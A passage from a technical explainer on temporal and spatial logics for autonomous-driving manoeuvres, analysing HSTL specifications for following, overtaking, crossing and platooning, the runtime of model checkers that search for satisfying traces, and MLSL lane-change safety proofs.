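The original rule also prevents a cautious driver from leaving a free cell between the two vehicles. If the ego vehicle is in row 1 and the other vehicle stays in row 3, the ego vehicle must move up to row 2. Dropping the condition Front POV would permit waiting at any time, but a vehicle that never moves would then also comply.

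None of the three parts requires the other vehicle to start ahead, so a trace consisting of a single state with both vehicles in the same cell would satisfy the specification. Tulcan and colleagues exclude such a start in their test by adding collision freedom as a further formula. Their code labels this formula a "conclusion" and the rest "assumptions", but the distinction is only stylistic, since the program searches for traces on which all the formulas are true. Finding such a trace proves that safe following is possible, but not that the movement rules guarantee it.

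For a single lane, the guarantee is easy to prove by hand. The ego vehicle starts in the back row, so if the other vehicle starts in a different cell, it must be ahead. Suppose it is still ahead at some later step. It doesn't reverse, so at the next step it will be either in the cell just ahead of the ego vehicle's current cell or further on. In the first case, the ego vehicle waits. In the second, the ego vehicle advances and remains behind it. Therefore, if the vehicles don't collide at step 0, they never collide.

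On a wider grid, the other vehicle may be in a different lane for the whole trace, and "following" it then just means driving straight ahead.

### Moving out from behind a hazard

In the next scenario, the ego vehicle has a hazard somewhere ahead in its lane and another vehicle beside it on the right. It must keep going straight until it moves into the right-hand lane behind the other vehicle. With names for the two manoeuvres, the specification is

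@SV (Right POV ∧ ⟨Front⟩□h ∧ (*straight* U *right*))

where

- *straight* is @SV ↓v ○@SV (Back v ∧ □¬h)
- *right* is @SV ↓v ○@SV (Left v ∧ ⟨Front⟩POV ∧ [Front]□¬h)

The part before the until operator describes the scene at step 0. ⟨Front⟩□h means that some cell ahead contains a hazard now and at every later step, so the hazard doesn't move. *Straight* is true at a step if the ego vehicle next moves one cell forward, into a cell that stays free of hazards from then on. *Right* is true if the ego vehicle next moves one lane to the right, where the other vehicle is somewhere ahead and no cell ahead ever contains a hazard.

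A grid of three rows and two lanes is large enough for an example. As before, (2, 1) is row 2 of the left lane.

| Step | Ego vehicle | Other vehicle | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |

At step 0, the other vehicle is to the right and the hazard is two cells ahead. *Right* is false because the ego vehicle's next move is forward, and *straight* is true because (2, 1) never contains a hazard. At step 1, *right* is true because the ego vehicle moves to (2, 2), the other vehicle is then directly ahead at (3, 2), and the right-hand lane is clear. The until holds because *straight* is true at every step before *right* becomes true.

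The until operator orders the manoeuvres without fixing when the lane change happens. The ego vehicle could have moved right immediately, as long as the other vehicle was ahead of it by the next step. It could not have gone straight a second time, because the hazard was in the way. Both manoeuvres use the ordinary next (○), so the lane change must happen before the trace ends.

The ego vehicle moves directly sideways here, which no ordinary car can do. It makes no progress along the road during this move, so the other vehicle gets ahead even though both cover one cell per step.

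Much else remains open:

- The formula constrains the other vehicle's position only at step 0 and just after the lane change. In between, it may be anywhere. If it were at (2, 1) at step 1, in the ego vehicle's own cell, the specification would still be true.
- After the lane change, the ego vehicle may go anywhere, including into the hazard it has just avoided.
- Hazards may appear and disappear in any cell that the formula doesn't mention. Tulcan and colleagues note that this makes the traces less realistic and the search for them intractably large.

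Adding collision freedom and a fixed motion formula for each vehicle would close the gaps that concern the vehicles. But the specification is too strict about hazards, because □¬h requires each cell the ego vehicle drives through to stay free of them for the rest of the trace. A box that falls into one of these cells long after the ego vehicle has passed would make *straight* false. With ¬h instead, each cell would only have to be free of hazards when the ego vehicle enters it.

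Tulcan and colleagues test the formula on a grid of only two rows and two lanes. The hazard can only be in the cell directly ahead of the ego vehicle, which leaves no room to go straight. Every satisfying trace therefore begins with the lane change, and the test never exercises the first half of the until.

### Crossing another vehicle's path

At a crossing, the ego vehicle drives from the back of the grid to the front, and the other vehicle drives from left to right. The specification combines these formulas:

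- @POV ¬Left ⊤ ∧ @SV ¬Back ⊤ places the other vehicle at the left edge and the ego vehicle at the back edge at the start.
- □@POV ↓v ●@POV Left v moves the other vehicle one cell to the right at every step.
- □@SV ↓v ●@SV ((¬POV ∧ Back v) ∨ (v ∧ Front POV)) is the same rule for the ego vehicle as in safe following.
- □@SV ¬POV is collision freedom.

The other vehicle has the right of way, although there is no proposition for priority. It has only one permitted move, so it never slows down, and only the ego vehicle yields.

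On a grid of three rows and three lanes, the ego vehicle might start at (1, 2) and the other vehicle at (2, 1). At step 1 the other vehicle reaches (2, 2), directly ahead of the ego vehicle, which has stayed at (1, 2). At step 2 the other vehicle moves to (2, 3), and the ego vehicle moves up to (2, 2).

The present-only rule that worked for following would cause a crash here. At step 0, the cell ahead of the ego vehicle is free, so the ego vehicle would enter (2, 2) just as the other vehicle arrived from the side. Because the other vehicle's movement is completely predictable, a different spatial test solves the problem. It will be directly ahead at the next step if it is now one cell to the left of that position, which is Front Left POV. A rule based on the present can use this instead of Front POV:

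□@SV ↓v ((Front Left POV ∧ ●@SV v) ∨ (¬Front Left POV ∧ ●@SV Back v))

It works only if the other vehicle really keeps its speed and direction.

Front, Back, Left and Right are directions on the grid and don't turn with the vehicle. The other vehicle drives from left to right, so the cell directly in front of it is given by Right. If a vehicle turned a corner, the specification would need different operators for "ahead" before and after the turn.

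### Overtaking

Overtaking takes place on a road with two lanes. The ego vehicle starts in the back row of the right-hand lane. The other vehicle always stays in that lane, where it waits or moves one cell forward at each step. Four named formulas describe what the ego vehicle does:

| Name | Formula | Move |
|---|---|---|
| *forward* | @SV ↓v ●@SV Back v | One cell forward |
| *out* | @SV ↓v (Front POV ∧ ●@SV Back Right v) | Diagonally into the left lane, from directly behind the other vehicle |
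| *fast* | @SV ↓v ●@SV Back Back v | Two cells forward |
| *in* | @SV ↓v ●@SV Back Left v | Diagonally back into the right lane |

Put together in order, they give

*forward* U (*out* ∧ ●(*fast* ∧ ●(*fast* ∧ ●(*in* ∧ ●□*forward*))))

The ego vehicle drives forward until it is directly behind the other vehicle, then pulls out. It makes two double steps, returns to its lane and continues at normal speed. The specification also requires that the vehicles never collide.

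In the shortest full overtaking, the other vehicle is directly ahead at the start. If it moves forward at every step, the positions are these:

| Step | Ego vehicle | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 2) |
| 3 | (6, 1) | (5, 2) |
| 4 | (7, 2) | (6, 2) |

The ego vehicle has to get from one row behind the other vehicle to one row ahead, and each double step gains one row, so two double steps are exactly enough. With only one, both vehicles would reach (5, 2) at step 3. Even with two, the ego vehicle may pull in with no free cell between it and the vehicle it has passed.

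The manoeuvre takes the ego vehicle forward by 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 rows, so the grid must have at least seven. Tulcan and colleagues test the specification on a grid with four rows. The ego vehicle can pull out and make one double step, which takes it to the front row. It can never return to its lane, so no trace in these tests contains a completed overtaking.

The search finds satisfying traces anyway, because weak next is true at the end of a trace. If the trace ends while the ego vehicle is in the left lane, every outstanding ● is true by default. A single-state trace with the ego vehicle directly behind the other vehicle also satisfies the whole specification. Tulcan and colleagues vary the maximum trace length from two states to five, but the last increase can't add any satisfying traces, because the ego vehicle gains at least one row at every step and runs out of road after four states.

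A manoeuvre with a goal needs some formula that requires the goal. Here, adding

◇@POV ⟨Front⟩SV

would be enough. At some step, the ego vehicle must be ahead of the other vehicle in the same lane. It can't be there at the start, because it begins in the back row. On four rows, no trace would satisfy the extended specification, and the search would reveal at once that the road was too short.

The tests were meant to measure how quickly the programs search for traces, and incomplete manoeuvres may serve that purpose. But the tests don't show that the formula correctly describes a complete overtaking manoeuvre.

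### Joining a platoon

In the last specification, a platoon drives in the left lane and the ego vehicle starts in the right-hand lane. Every member of the platoon always stays in its lane and moves one cell forward at each step. For a platoon of two, the rule for the ego vehicle is

□@SV ↓v ●@SV (Back v ∨ (Right v ∧ (Front POV₁ ∨ Front POV₂) ∧ ¬(POV₁ ∨ POV₂)))

The ego vehicle either drives one cell forward or moves one lane to the left. It may move left only if the cell it enters contains no platoon member and has one directly ahead. Finally, the specification requires that the ego vehicle and each platoon member do not collide.

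Suppose the ego vehicle is at (1, 2) and the platoon occupies (1, 1) and (2, 1). At the next step the platoon is at (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the ego vehicle can move sideways into (1, 1), directly behind the last member. From then on all three advance together. As in the hazard scenario, the ego vehicle does not advance during the sideways move, so the platoon gains one row on it.

The formula permits the ego vehicle to join but doesn't require it to. If the ego vehicle drives straight ahead in the right-hand lane for the whole trace, Back v is true after every step and the specification is satisfied. Adding ◇@SV ¬Left ⊤, which means that the ego vehicle reaches the left lane at some point, would require it to join.

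Collision freedom applies only to pairs that include the ego vehicle, so platoon members may share cells, and in some of the tests they must. Tulcan and colleagues use five rows, traces of at most three states and platoons of two to five vehicles. In a three-state trace, every member advances twice, so it must start in one of the first three rows of the left lane. At least two vehicles in a platoon of four or five therefore share a cell throughout the trace. Relative motion formulas such as □@POV₂ Front POV₁ would keep the members apart, one behind the other.

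### Collisions between steps

Collision freedom doesn't rule out an exchange, in which two vehicles trade places in one step. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of multi-agent pathfinding, gives an example in which two agents move side by side for two steps and then swap places. If their columns are lanes, the agents are two adjacent cars that change into each other's lanes at the same moment.

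The movement rules for following, crossing, overtaking and platoon joining prevent such an exchange of cells. The hazard specification has no movement rule for the other vehicle, so the two vehicles can exchange cells while the ego vehicle is driving straight.

Stern and colleagues point out that forbidding following conflicts also forbids exchanges, since each vehicle in an exchange enters a cell the other has just left. The rule also excludes rotations, such as four vehicles in a square block all moving one cell around it at the same time. It would forbid tight platoons too, because a line of cars couldn't advance together without free cells between them.

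Double steps create another blind spot. Suppose that, during the overtaking in the last table, an oncoming vehicle named OV drives down the left lane at one cell per step. Its fixed motion formula is □@OV ↓v ●@OV Front v. The outcome depends on where it starts:

| Step | Ego vehicle | OV from row 8 | OV from row 9 | OV from row 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Row 1, right | Row 8 | Row 9 | Row 10 |
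| 1 | Row 2, left | Row 7 | Row 8 | Row 9 |
| 2 | Row 4, left | Row 6 | Row 7 | Row 8 |
| 3 | Row 6, left | Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 |
| 4 | Row 7, right | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 |

If the oncoming vehicle starts in row 10, it narrowly gets past the ego vehicle. If it starts in row 9, the two meet in row 6 at step 3, and □@SV ¬OV is false. If it starts in row 8, they drive through each other between steps 2 and 3, when the ego vehicle moves from row 4 to row 6 and the oncoming vehicle moves from row 6 to row 5 in the same lane. But □@SV ¬OV is true, because they never share a cell. They don't exchange cells either, because the oncoming vehicle ends up in row 5 and not in row 4. A formula that forbids only shared cells and exchanges would therefore allow this head-on collision.

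What gives it away is the change of order within the lane:

□¬(@SV ⟨Front⟩OV ∧ ○@OV ⟨Front⟩SV)

This formula forbids any step in which the oncoming vehicle is ahead of the ego vehicle beforehand and the ego vehicle is further up the same lane afterwards. It covers the case that starts in row 8 and exchanges between a vehicle and an oncoming one in the same lane. The case of two cars changing lanes into each other still requires the separate formula for exchanges.

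### Metres, seconds and speed

HSTL doesn't specify the size of its cells or the duration of its steps, but a system that plans real movements has to choose both. Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, built such a system for a simulated rural road with oncoming traffic. They used temporal logic and a grid, but not HSTL. Their cells are 21 metres long and their steps last about three seconds, roughly the time a manoeuvre takes in the simulator. A vehicle that moves one cell per step travels at 25.2 km/h, the normal speed of all vehicles, and one that moves two cells per step travels at 50.4 km/h. When braking, the ego vehicle takes two steps to cover one cell.

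The ego vehicle stays at position 10 along the road instead of moving up a grid, and the other vehicles move relative to it. The ego vehicle can change lanes, but it never reaches the end of the road. If it accelerates, a vehicle ahead comes one cell closer and an oncoming vehicle comes three cells closer.

Cells this long make distances very uncertain. An oncoming vehicle may be at the near or the far end of its cell, which makes up to three seconds' difference to the time available for overtaking. Pagojus and colleagues therefore added a danger zone that keeps the ego vehicle out of the oncoming vehicle's cell and the cells on either side of it. In HSTL this would be

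□@SV ¬(OV ∨ Front OV ∨ Back OV)

The zone also solves the problem of vehicles that jump past each other. It is three cells long, and the oncoming vehicle approaches by at most three cells per step, so that vehicle can't pass the ego vehicle without making the zone formula false at some step. In the last table, the formula rejects the start in row 8 because the oncoming vehicle is directly behind the ego vehicle at step 3. It also rejects the narrow escape from row 10. The closest acceptable start is row 11, ten cells ahead of the ego vehicle. With 21-metre cells, that is 210 metres, the same distance at which Pagojus and colleagues require an oncoming vehicle to be detected before the ego vehicle passes a single car.

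But the danger zone can also make a crash inevitable by ruling out manoeuvres that would have prevented it. When the ego vehicle had passed one of two cars and found no gap before the next, it could sometimes have braked and dropped back behind the first. The zone ruled this out even where there might have been enough room. Pagojus and colleagues had to add a second model, without the zone, for getting back into any gap in the lane.

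Smaller cells would reduce the need for such margins and allow finer differences in speed, since the smallest difference is one cell per step. With three-second steps and 5-metre cells, a length that Pagojus and colleagues mention from related work, the smallest difference would be 6 km/h instead of 25.2 km/h. However, a vehicle at 48 km/h would then move eight cells in a step, and a formula that covers only the cell where the vehicle lands would ignore the seven in between. Shorter steps would reduce the number of skipped cells, but would make speed differences coarse again unless the cells shrank too.

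On a fine enough grid, the cells are shorter than the vehicles. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) notes that robots with a real shape and size are more likely to conflict in neighbouring cells as grid resolution increases. An HSTL name marks only one cell, so on a fine grid □@SV ¬POV would allow two trucks to overlap by most of their length. The specification would have to exclude every nearby position, much as the danger zone does.

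None of these refinements helps if the system assigns vehicles to the wrong cells. Pagojus and colleagues ran their simulation twelve times, each time until it failed, and the ego vehicle overtook 2,672 vehicles in total. The planner always proposed a manoeuvre, and every one was collision-free on the grid. Eleven of the twelve failures came from the sensors. In six, the ego vehicle detected an empty cell between two cars where there was none, and in two it placed two cars in the same cell. In the other three, it detected a car that did not exist.

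## Searching for traces that satisfy a formula

For HSTL, Tulcan and colleagues wrote an evaluator and three model checkers. The evaluator determines whether a formula is true at one cell of one trace, and the model checkers generate traces and run the evaluator on each. Evaluating a single trace is quick, but searching is slow because even a grid of four cells can have millions of traces.

### Evaluating one trace

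The evaluator applies HSTL's truth conditions starting with the outermost operator. To evaluate Front φ, for example, it evaluates φ one cell further forward. The formula gets shorter each time, until only a name or a proposition remains, which the evaluator looks up in the current state.

Until is harder, because it may concern every remaining step. The evaluator handles φ U ψ at step k like this:

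1. If ψ is true at step k, the formula is true.
2. If ψ is false and k is the last step, the formula is false.
3. Otherwise, the formula is true if φ is true at step k and φ U ψ is true at step k+1.

Plain recursion would repeat a lot of work on nested formulas. For example, ◇◇◇◇◇h means the same as ◇h, but on a trace of ten states with no hazard, plain recursion looks up h 2,002 times, even though h has only one value per state. The evaluator therefore stores each result in a table, indexed by step and subformula. The table has about |t|·|φ| entries, where |t| is the number of states and |φ| is the length of the formula.

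Most entries take a fixed amount of work, but for ↓v the evaluator copies the trace and writes the current cell into every remaining state as the position of v. That takes up to |t| operations, so Tulcan and colleagues give the total running time as O(|t|²·|φ|), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to that product. The extra factor of |t| hardly matters for a trace of three states, but an hour's drive recorded ten times a second has 36,000 states. An evaluator could avoid most of this extra work by storing the cell of v once, since it is the same in every state.

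There is a problem with the table, however. A step and a part of the formula don't always determine a result, because the viewpoint may differ. In the three-step trace used earlier to explain the operators, the ego vehicle occupies (2, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the other vehicle occupies (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The formula □@SV ◇POV is false there, because the ego vehicle is at (2, 1) at step 1 and the other vehicle never enters that cell. But the pseudocode returns "true":

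- At step 0, it evaluates ◇POV from (2, 2). The other vehicle arrives there at step 1, so the table now has ◇POV as true at step 1.
- At step 1, it needs ◇POV from (2, 1). It finds the stored result for step 1 and uses it, although that result belongs to a different cell.
- At step 2, both vehicles are at (3, 1), so ◇POV is true.

A correct table must also record the viewpoint and the cells named using ↓. Tulcan and colleagues remark that the keys in their implementation include the trace and the position, so the program may avoid the error in the pseudocode. But the table can then have several entries for the same part of the formula at the same step, and these aren't counted in their proof of the time bound.

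The movement rules for following, crossing, overtaking and platoon joining avoid this problem. After each jump to a vehicle, they refer only to the next step, so the evaluator reaches each later step from a single cell. The hazard specification can trigger it because its until formula evaluates □¬h from a new cell each time the ego vehicle goes straight. The error could not appear in the published test because the road is too short for the ego vehicle to go straight.

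### Generating every trace

The baseline model checker generates all possible states, combines them into all possible traces up to a maximum length, and evaluates the formula on each trace from every cell. It outputs a list of traces, each with the cells where the formula is true. If every part of the formula that depends on place comes after an @, the formula is true at every cell or at none, so evaluating it from one cell would be enough.

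To count the traces, let the grid have w·h cells, and let m now be the number of vehicles and n the maximum number of states in a trace. Without propositions, each vehicle can be in any of w·h cells, so there are (w·h)^m states. A trace of k states involves k such choices, which gives (w·h)^(mk) traces. Adding up the lengths from 1 to n gives

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (w·h)^(mk)

A proposition multiplies the number of states by 2^(w·h), because it may be true on any set of cells. In the hazard test, there are two vehicles and one proposition on a grid of two rows and two lanes. The vehicles have 4² = 16 arrangements and the hazard has 2⁴ = 16, so there are 256 states. The number of traces with up to three states is

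256 + 256² + 256³ = 16,843,008

which is exactly the figure that Tulcan and colleagues report. The baseline gets through these in a little over a minute. A fourth state would multiply the number by about 256 and the time to more than four hours. One more row would be even worse: with six cells there are 2,304 states and over 12 billion traces of three states.

### Leaving out traces early

Both faster model checkers use assumptions to avoid generating traces that cannot satisfy the specification. The "optimized" algorithm uses global state formulas, which have the form □α. It first selects the states in which α is true when evaluated from every cell, then builds traces only from these. In the overtaking scenario on four rows and two lanes, two vehicles have 8² = 64 possible states. The other vehicle must stay in the right-hand lane, which leaves it four cells, and the ego vehicle must be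 in one of the seven remaining cells, so only 4 × 7 = 28 states are left.

The "motion" algorithm also uses the idioms for movement. It builds traces one step at a time and considers only the next positions that an assumption allows. The number of possibilities for a vehicle at each step is its branching factor:

| Assumption about the vehicle | Branching factor |
|---|---|
| It never moves | 1 |
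| Its position depends on another vehicle's | 1 |
| It has a fixed list of permitted moves | The number of moves |
| None of these | w·h |

If s is the number of permitted initial states and b is the product of all the branching factors, the algorithm checks at most about

s · (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹)

traces. In the overtaking scenario, the other vehicle may wait or advance, so its branching factor is 2 instead of 8. The ego vehicle's manoeuvres don't have the form of a fixed motion assumption, so its factor remains 8, and b is 16. For traces of up to three states, the baseline generates 266,304 traces, the optimized algorithm 22,764, and the motion algorithm at most 7,644.

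Adding a formula that doesn't change the specification's meaning can reduce this limit further. Every move in the overtaking specification is one cell forward, two cells forward, or diagonally forward to either side. Stating these four moves as a fixed motion assumption for the ego vehicle would halve b and reduce the limit to 2,044 traces.

Conditions on the initial state, such as "the ego vehicle begins in the back row", don't help either algorithm, because they aren't among the idioms. The motion algorithm generates traces from every initial state that satisfies the global and relative assumptions, and rejects traces that start incorrectly only in the final check. In the crossing scenario on nine cells, it begins with 72 collision-free states, although the starting conditions allow only eight.

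The motion algorithm also doesn't allow a vehicle to depend on one that itself depends on another. In a platoon of three, the third vehicle can't be tied to the second if the second is tied to the first. Both must be tied directly to the leader, as □@POV₃ Front Front POV₁ does for the third.

### The direction of permitted moves

The list of moves has different meanings in the definition of fixed motion and the pseudocode of the motion algorithm. In the definition, the directions lead from the new cell to the old one, so a vehicle that may wait or drive forward has the list "stay, Back". The pseudocode applies the list to the old cell to find the new one, so "stay, Back" produces traces in which the vehicle waits or reverses. If the program then checks these traces against the full specification, it rejects every one in which the vehicle reverses, but the traces in which it drives forward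 are still missing. The proof that the algorithm finds all the right traces contains the same mismatch.

Replacing each direction in the list with its opposite before generating positions fixes the error. The number of moves stays the same, so the limit on the number of traces does too. The error may be only in the paper, since Tulcan and colleagues report a single number of satisfying traces per test for all three algorithms, which suggests that their programs gave the same results.

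### Measured times

Tulcan and colleagues ran seven test cases: the five driving scenarios and two basic formulas, one about moving left and right and the other about two names that always share a cell. They used a workstation with 32 GB of memory and an i7-14700 processor, and stopped any run after ten minutes. Here are some of the results, in seconds:

| Scenario | Cells | Maximum states | Baseline | Optimized | Motion |
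|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 9 | 3 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 0.686 |
| Hazard | 4 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.799 |
| Crossing | 9 | 3 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 0.121 |
| Crossing | 16 | 4 | timeout | timeout | 25.0 |
| Overtaking | 8 | 3 | 11.1 | 1.58 | 0.266 |
| Overtaking | 8 | 4 | timeout | 46.8 | 3.63 |
| Overtaking | 8 | 5 | timeout | timeout | 48.2 |
| Platoon of five | 10 | 3 | timeout | timeout | 101.45 |

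The motion algorithm is much faster wherever vehicles have fixed motion. In the hazard scenario it is almost three times slower than the baseline, because it has no assumptions to use and each trace takes longer to generate. Tulcan and colleagues designed that test so that the algorithm could save no time, and to show how poorly the search handles propositions. The two basic formulas also contained little that the faster algorithms could use to speed up the search.

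The optimized algorithm was also slower than the baseline in the smaller crossing test. The only useful assumption there is collision freedom, which removes only nine of the 81 states. The same reduction applies to the following test on nine cells, where the optimized algorithm was slightly faster. Differences of this size may be noise, since the computer was also running other programs.

Tulcan and colleagues call the improvement exponential. The gap between the algorithms does grow exponentially with the length of the trace, but so does the motion algorithm's running time. In the overtaking test, going from four states to five made the motion algorithm about 13 times slower, close to the branching factor of 16. The ego vehicle needs at least seven rows, and so 14 cells, to complete an overtaking, which would raise the branching factor to 28.

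Adding vehicles slows the search less if their movement is predictable. Each vehicle added to the platoon still made the motion algorithm about four times slower, from 1.75 seconds for two vehicles to 101.45 seconds for five. Platoon members always drive one cell forward, so they don't increase the branching factor. The extra time comes from their starting positions, which the search chooses separately for each member. Fixing these positions relative to the leader's would remove most of the extra time.

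Longer traces take much more time to find, so it makes sense to try short ones first. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024), which uses optimization to find traces that satisfy Signal Temporal Logic formulas, suggests starting with a small search bound and raising it only if the search fails. In the HSTL overtaking test, running the motion algorithm with limits of two, three and four states before trying five would add only about 8% to the total time.

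### Finding a trace and proving a requirement

The HSTL model checkers search for traces on which the movement rules and the safety goal are both true, so they show only that safe driving is possible. Proving safety requires searching for a trace on which the rules and the negated goal are both true. If an exhaustive search finds no such trace, the rules guarantee the goal for that grid and maximum trace length. For safe following, the negated goal is ◇@SV POV, which means the vehicles share a cell at some step.

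This search immediately finds the single-state trace mentioned earlier, with both vehicles in the same cell of the back row. In one longer counterexample from the same start, the other vehicle moves to row 2 while the ego vehicle waits in row 1, as its rule requires.

So the safe-following rules don't guarantee safety without the further assumption @SV ¬POV, which puts the vehicles in different cells at the start. With it, the search on a single lane finds no counterexample of any length, as the earlier proof by hand guarantees.

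Running this search with the faster algorithms requires removing collision freedom from the assumptions. Otherwise, the program discards every state that contains a collision before the search begins, so it finds no collisions.

Even a correctly run search may find nothing simply because the assumptions contradict each other, so that no trace, safe or unsafe, satisfies them. Running the original search as well would reveal the contradiction, since it would also find nothing.

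A rule may also leave the ego vehicle without any permitted move. Suppose the following rule had no option to wait:

□@SV ↓v ●@SV (¬POV ∧ Back v)

If a parked car is directly ahead, the rule requires the ego vehicle to advance into a free cell, but there isn't one. No next state satisfies the rule, so the trace ends before any collision. If the vehicles start in separate cells, the search for a collision would find nothing, although a controller could not obey this rule on a real road. To catch such cases, one would have to look for traces that can't continue and check whether the grid's edge is the only reason they stop.

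All these results hold only up to the chosen grid size and trace length. Proofs without such limits require other methods, like the one *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) uses for lane changes on motorways.

### Offline tests and motion plans

Tulcan and colleagues intend their model checkers for offline use, such as generating test cases, where a run of several minutes is acceptable. Each satisfying trace gives the starting positions and the other vehicles' movements. A simulator can reproduce these while the real controller drives the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's path in the trace is then only one example of acceptable behaviour.

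Control while driving is much more demanding. Control loops commonly run ten times a second, and the motion algorithm took 0.121 seconds on even the small crossing test. However, that time covers listing every satisfying trace, and a planner may need only one. The model checkers output each trace as soon as they find it, so the first may arrive much earlier, but this is not guaranteed.

For future work, Tulcan and colleagues propose using HSTL to link planning and control. A planner would express its intended manoeuvre as a trace, and the controller would turn it into continuous steering and braking. Another program would then convert the vehicle's actual path back into grid cells and check whether it followed the plan. This check needs only the evaluator, because there is just one trace.

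## Lane intervals and lane-change controllers

Hilscher and colleagues proved a lane-change procedure safe for any number of cars on an endless motorway, without HSTL's limits on grid size and trace length. Their language, Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL), keeps lanes discrete but uses real numbers instead of grid cells for positions along the road, and it has no fixed time steps. Its formulas refer only to the stretches of road that cars occupy or would occupy after a planned lane change.

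### Reservations, claims and views

All traffic on the MLSL motorway moves in the same direction. A car *reserves* a stretch of the lane it drives in. Before changing lanes, it *claims* a stretch of the neighbouring lane, much as a driver sets the turn signal. During the change, it reserves a stretch of both lanes.

Each stretch is as long as the car's safety envelope, which is the length of the car plus the distance it needs to brake to a standstill. The envelope begins at the rear of the car and extends forwards. If two envelopes overlap, the cars haven't necessarily touched, but one has entered the space that the other needs for an emergency stop. If they don't overlap, the car behind can stop before it reaches the place where the car ahead is now, even if the car ahead stops dead. (The responsibility-sensitive safety distance is less cautious on this point, because it assumes that the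 car ahead also needs room to stop.)

A traffic snapshot lists every car's reserved lanes, claimed lane, position, speed and acceleration. It can change in six ways:

- Time passes, and the cars move according to their speed and acceleration.
- A car changes its acceleration.
- A car claims a lane next to its own, provided it has only one reserved lane and no claim yet.
- A car withdraws its claim.
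- A car turns its claim into a reservation, so that it has two reserved lanes.
- A car gives up one of its two reserved lanes.

Any amount of time can pass, so a proof about all reachable snapshots covers every moment of the drive. Cars can't drive through each other between two steps, which HSTL allows.

Each car judges the traffic from its own *view*, which consists of a range of lanes, an interval along the road, and an owner. The standard view covers all lanes and extends equally far forwards and backwards, at least as far as the fastest car needs to stop. A *sensor function* gives the length of each car as the owner perceives it, which may be the car's whole envelope or only its body.

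Linker and Hilscher (2015), in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, give a snapshot with four cars, where E is the ego vehicle:

| Car | Reserved lanes | Claimed lane | Speed | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | none | 8 | 28 to 38 |
| B | 1 | none | 14 | 3.5 to 15 |
| C | 3 | none | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 11 | 14 to 27 |

E's view covers lanes 1 and 2 from position 12 to 42. It contains only the front part of B's envelope, from 12 to 15, and no part of C, which is in lane 3.

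### The chop operators

The formula re(c) is true on a view if the view consists of a single lane, has a length greater than zero, and lies entirely within car c's reservation. The formula cl(c) is defined the same way for claims. The formula *free* is true on a stretch of a single lane that contains no reservation or claim. If any of these formulas is true on a stretch of lane, it is also true on every shorter stretch within it. For example, re(E) is true in lane 2 from 14 to 27, so it is also true from 14 to 20.

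HSTL's operators move a viewpoint from cell to cell. MLSL's two chop operators instead cut a view into two smaller views and evaluate one formula on each:

- φ ⌢ ψ, the horizontal chop, is true if some point along the road divides the view so that φ is true on the part behind it and ψ on the part ahead.
- φ ⌣ ψ, the vertical chop, is true if the view can be split between two lanes so that φ is true on the lower-numbered lanes and ψ on the higher. The papers on MLSL print the two formulas one above the other.

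Both are needed to define ⟨φ⟩, "somewhere φ":

⟨φ⟩ = true ⌢ (true ⌣ φ ⌣ true) ⌢ true

This cuts away whatever lies behind, ahead and to either side, and leaves a piece of the view where φ is true. In E's view, the snapshot gives these results:

| Formula | Truth value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ re(A)⟩ | true | In lane 2, the gap from 27 to 28 separates the two reservations |
| ⟨re(E) ⌢ re(A)⟩ | false | The reservations don't touch |
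| ⟨re(B) ⌢ free⟩ | false | E's claim starts before B's reservation ends |
| ⟨cl(E) ⌣ re(E)⟩ | true | E's claim in lane 1 is beside its reservation in lane 2 |
| ⟨re(A) ⌣ re(A)⟩ | true | A is changing lanes and has reserved both |
| ⟨re(C)⟩ | false | C is outside the view |
| ⟨cl(E) ∧ re(B)⟩ | true | In lane 1, both cover the stretch from 14 to 15 |

It matters whether "and" is inside or outside the brackets. ⟨re(E)⟩ ∧ ⟨re(A)⟩ is true because both cars have a reservation somewhere in the view, whereas ⟨re(E) ∧ re(A)⟩ means that their reservations overlap, which is false here. The position of "or" makes no difference, since ⟨φ ∨ ψ⟩ is equivalent to ⟨φ⟩ ∨ ⟨ψ⟩.

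### Claim, check, reserve

Collision freedom in MLSL is the formula

∀c, d: c ≠ d → ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

where ∀ means "for all". No two cars have overlapping reservations. The snapshot satisfies it, because A and B are far apart in lane 1 and a gap separates E from A in lane 2.

Before it changes lanes, a car must also look for conflicts with its claim. The potential-collision check, with *ego* as the name of the view's owner, is

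pc(c) = c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

Hilscher and colleagues write the lane-change controller as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. If every car can perceive the others' full envelopes, it works like this:

1. The car drives in one lane, and its reservation overlaps with no other.
2. It claims a stretch of a neighbouring lane.
3. It checks whether pc(c) is true for any car c. If so, it withdraws the claim and goes back to driving in its lane.
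4. If there is no conflict, it turns the claim into a reservation within a set time. If a conflict arises before then, it withdraws the claim.
5. It changes lanes, also within a set time, and keeps both lanes reserved meanwhile.
6. It gives up the old lane.

In the snapshot, E has just claimed lane 1. Since pc(B) is true, E has to withdraw the claim. It could then claim lane 3, where C's envelope ends at 9 and E's claim would begin at 14. None of the four cars would be in the way, so E could reserve the stretch and move over. The view in the example leaves out lane 3, so the controller uses the standard view with all lanes for this decision.

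The procedure also prevents two cars side by side from swapping lanes, a collision that HSTL's formula for collision freedom misses. Each car would have to claim space that the other has reserved, so both would have to withdraw their claims.

### Safety for any number of cars

The proof assumes that the first snapshot is safe, that every car has a distance controller that keeps a safe snapshot safe while time passes and cars accelerate or brake, and that every car uses the lane-change controller.

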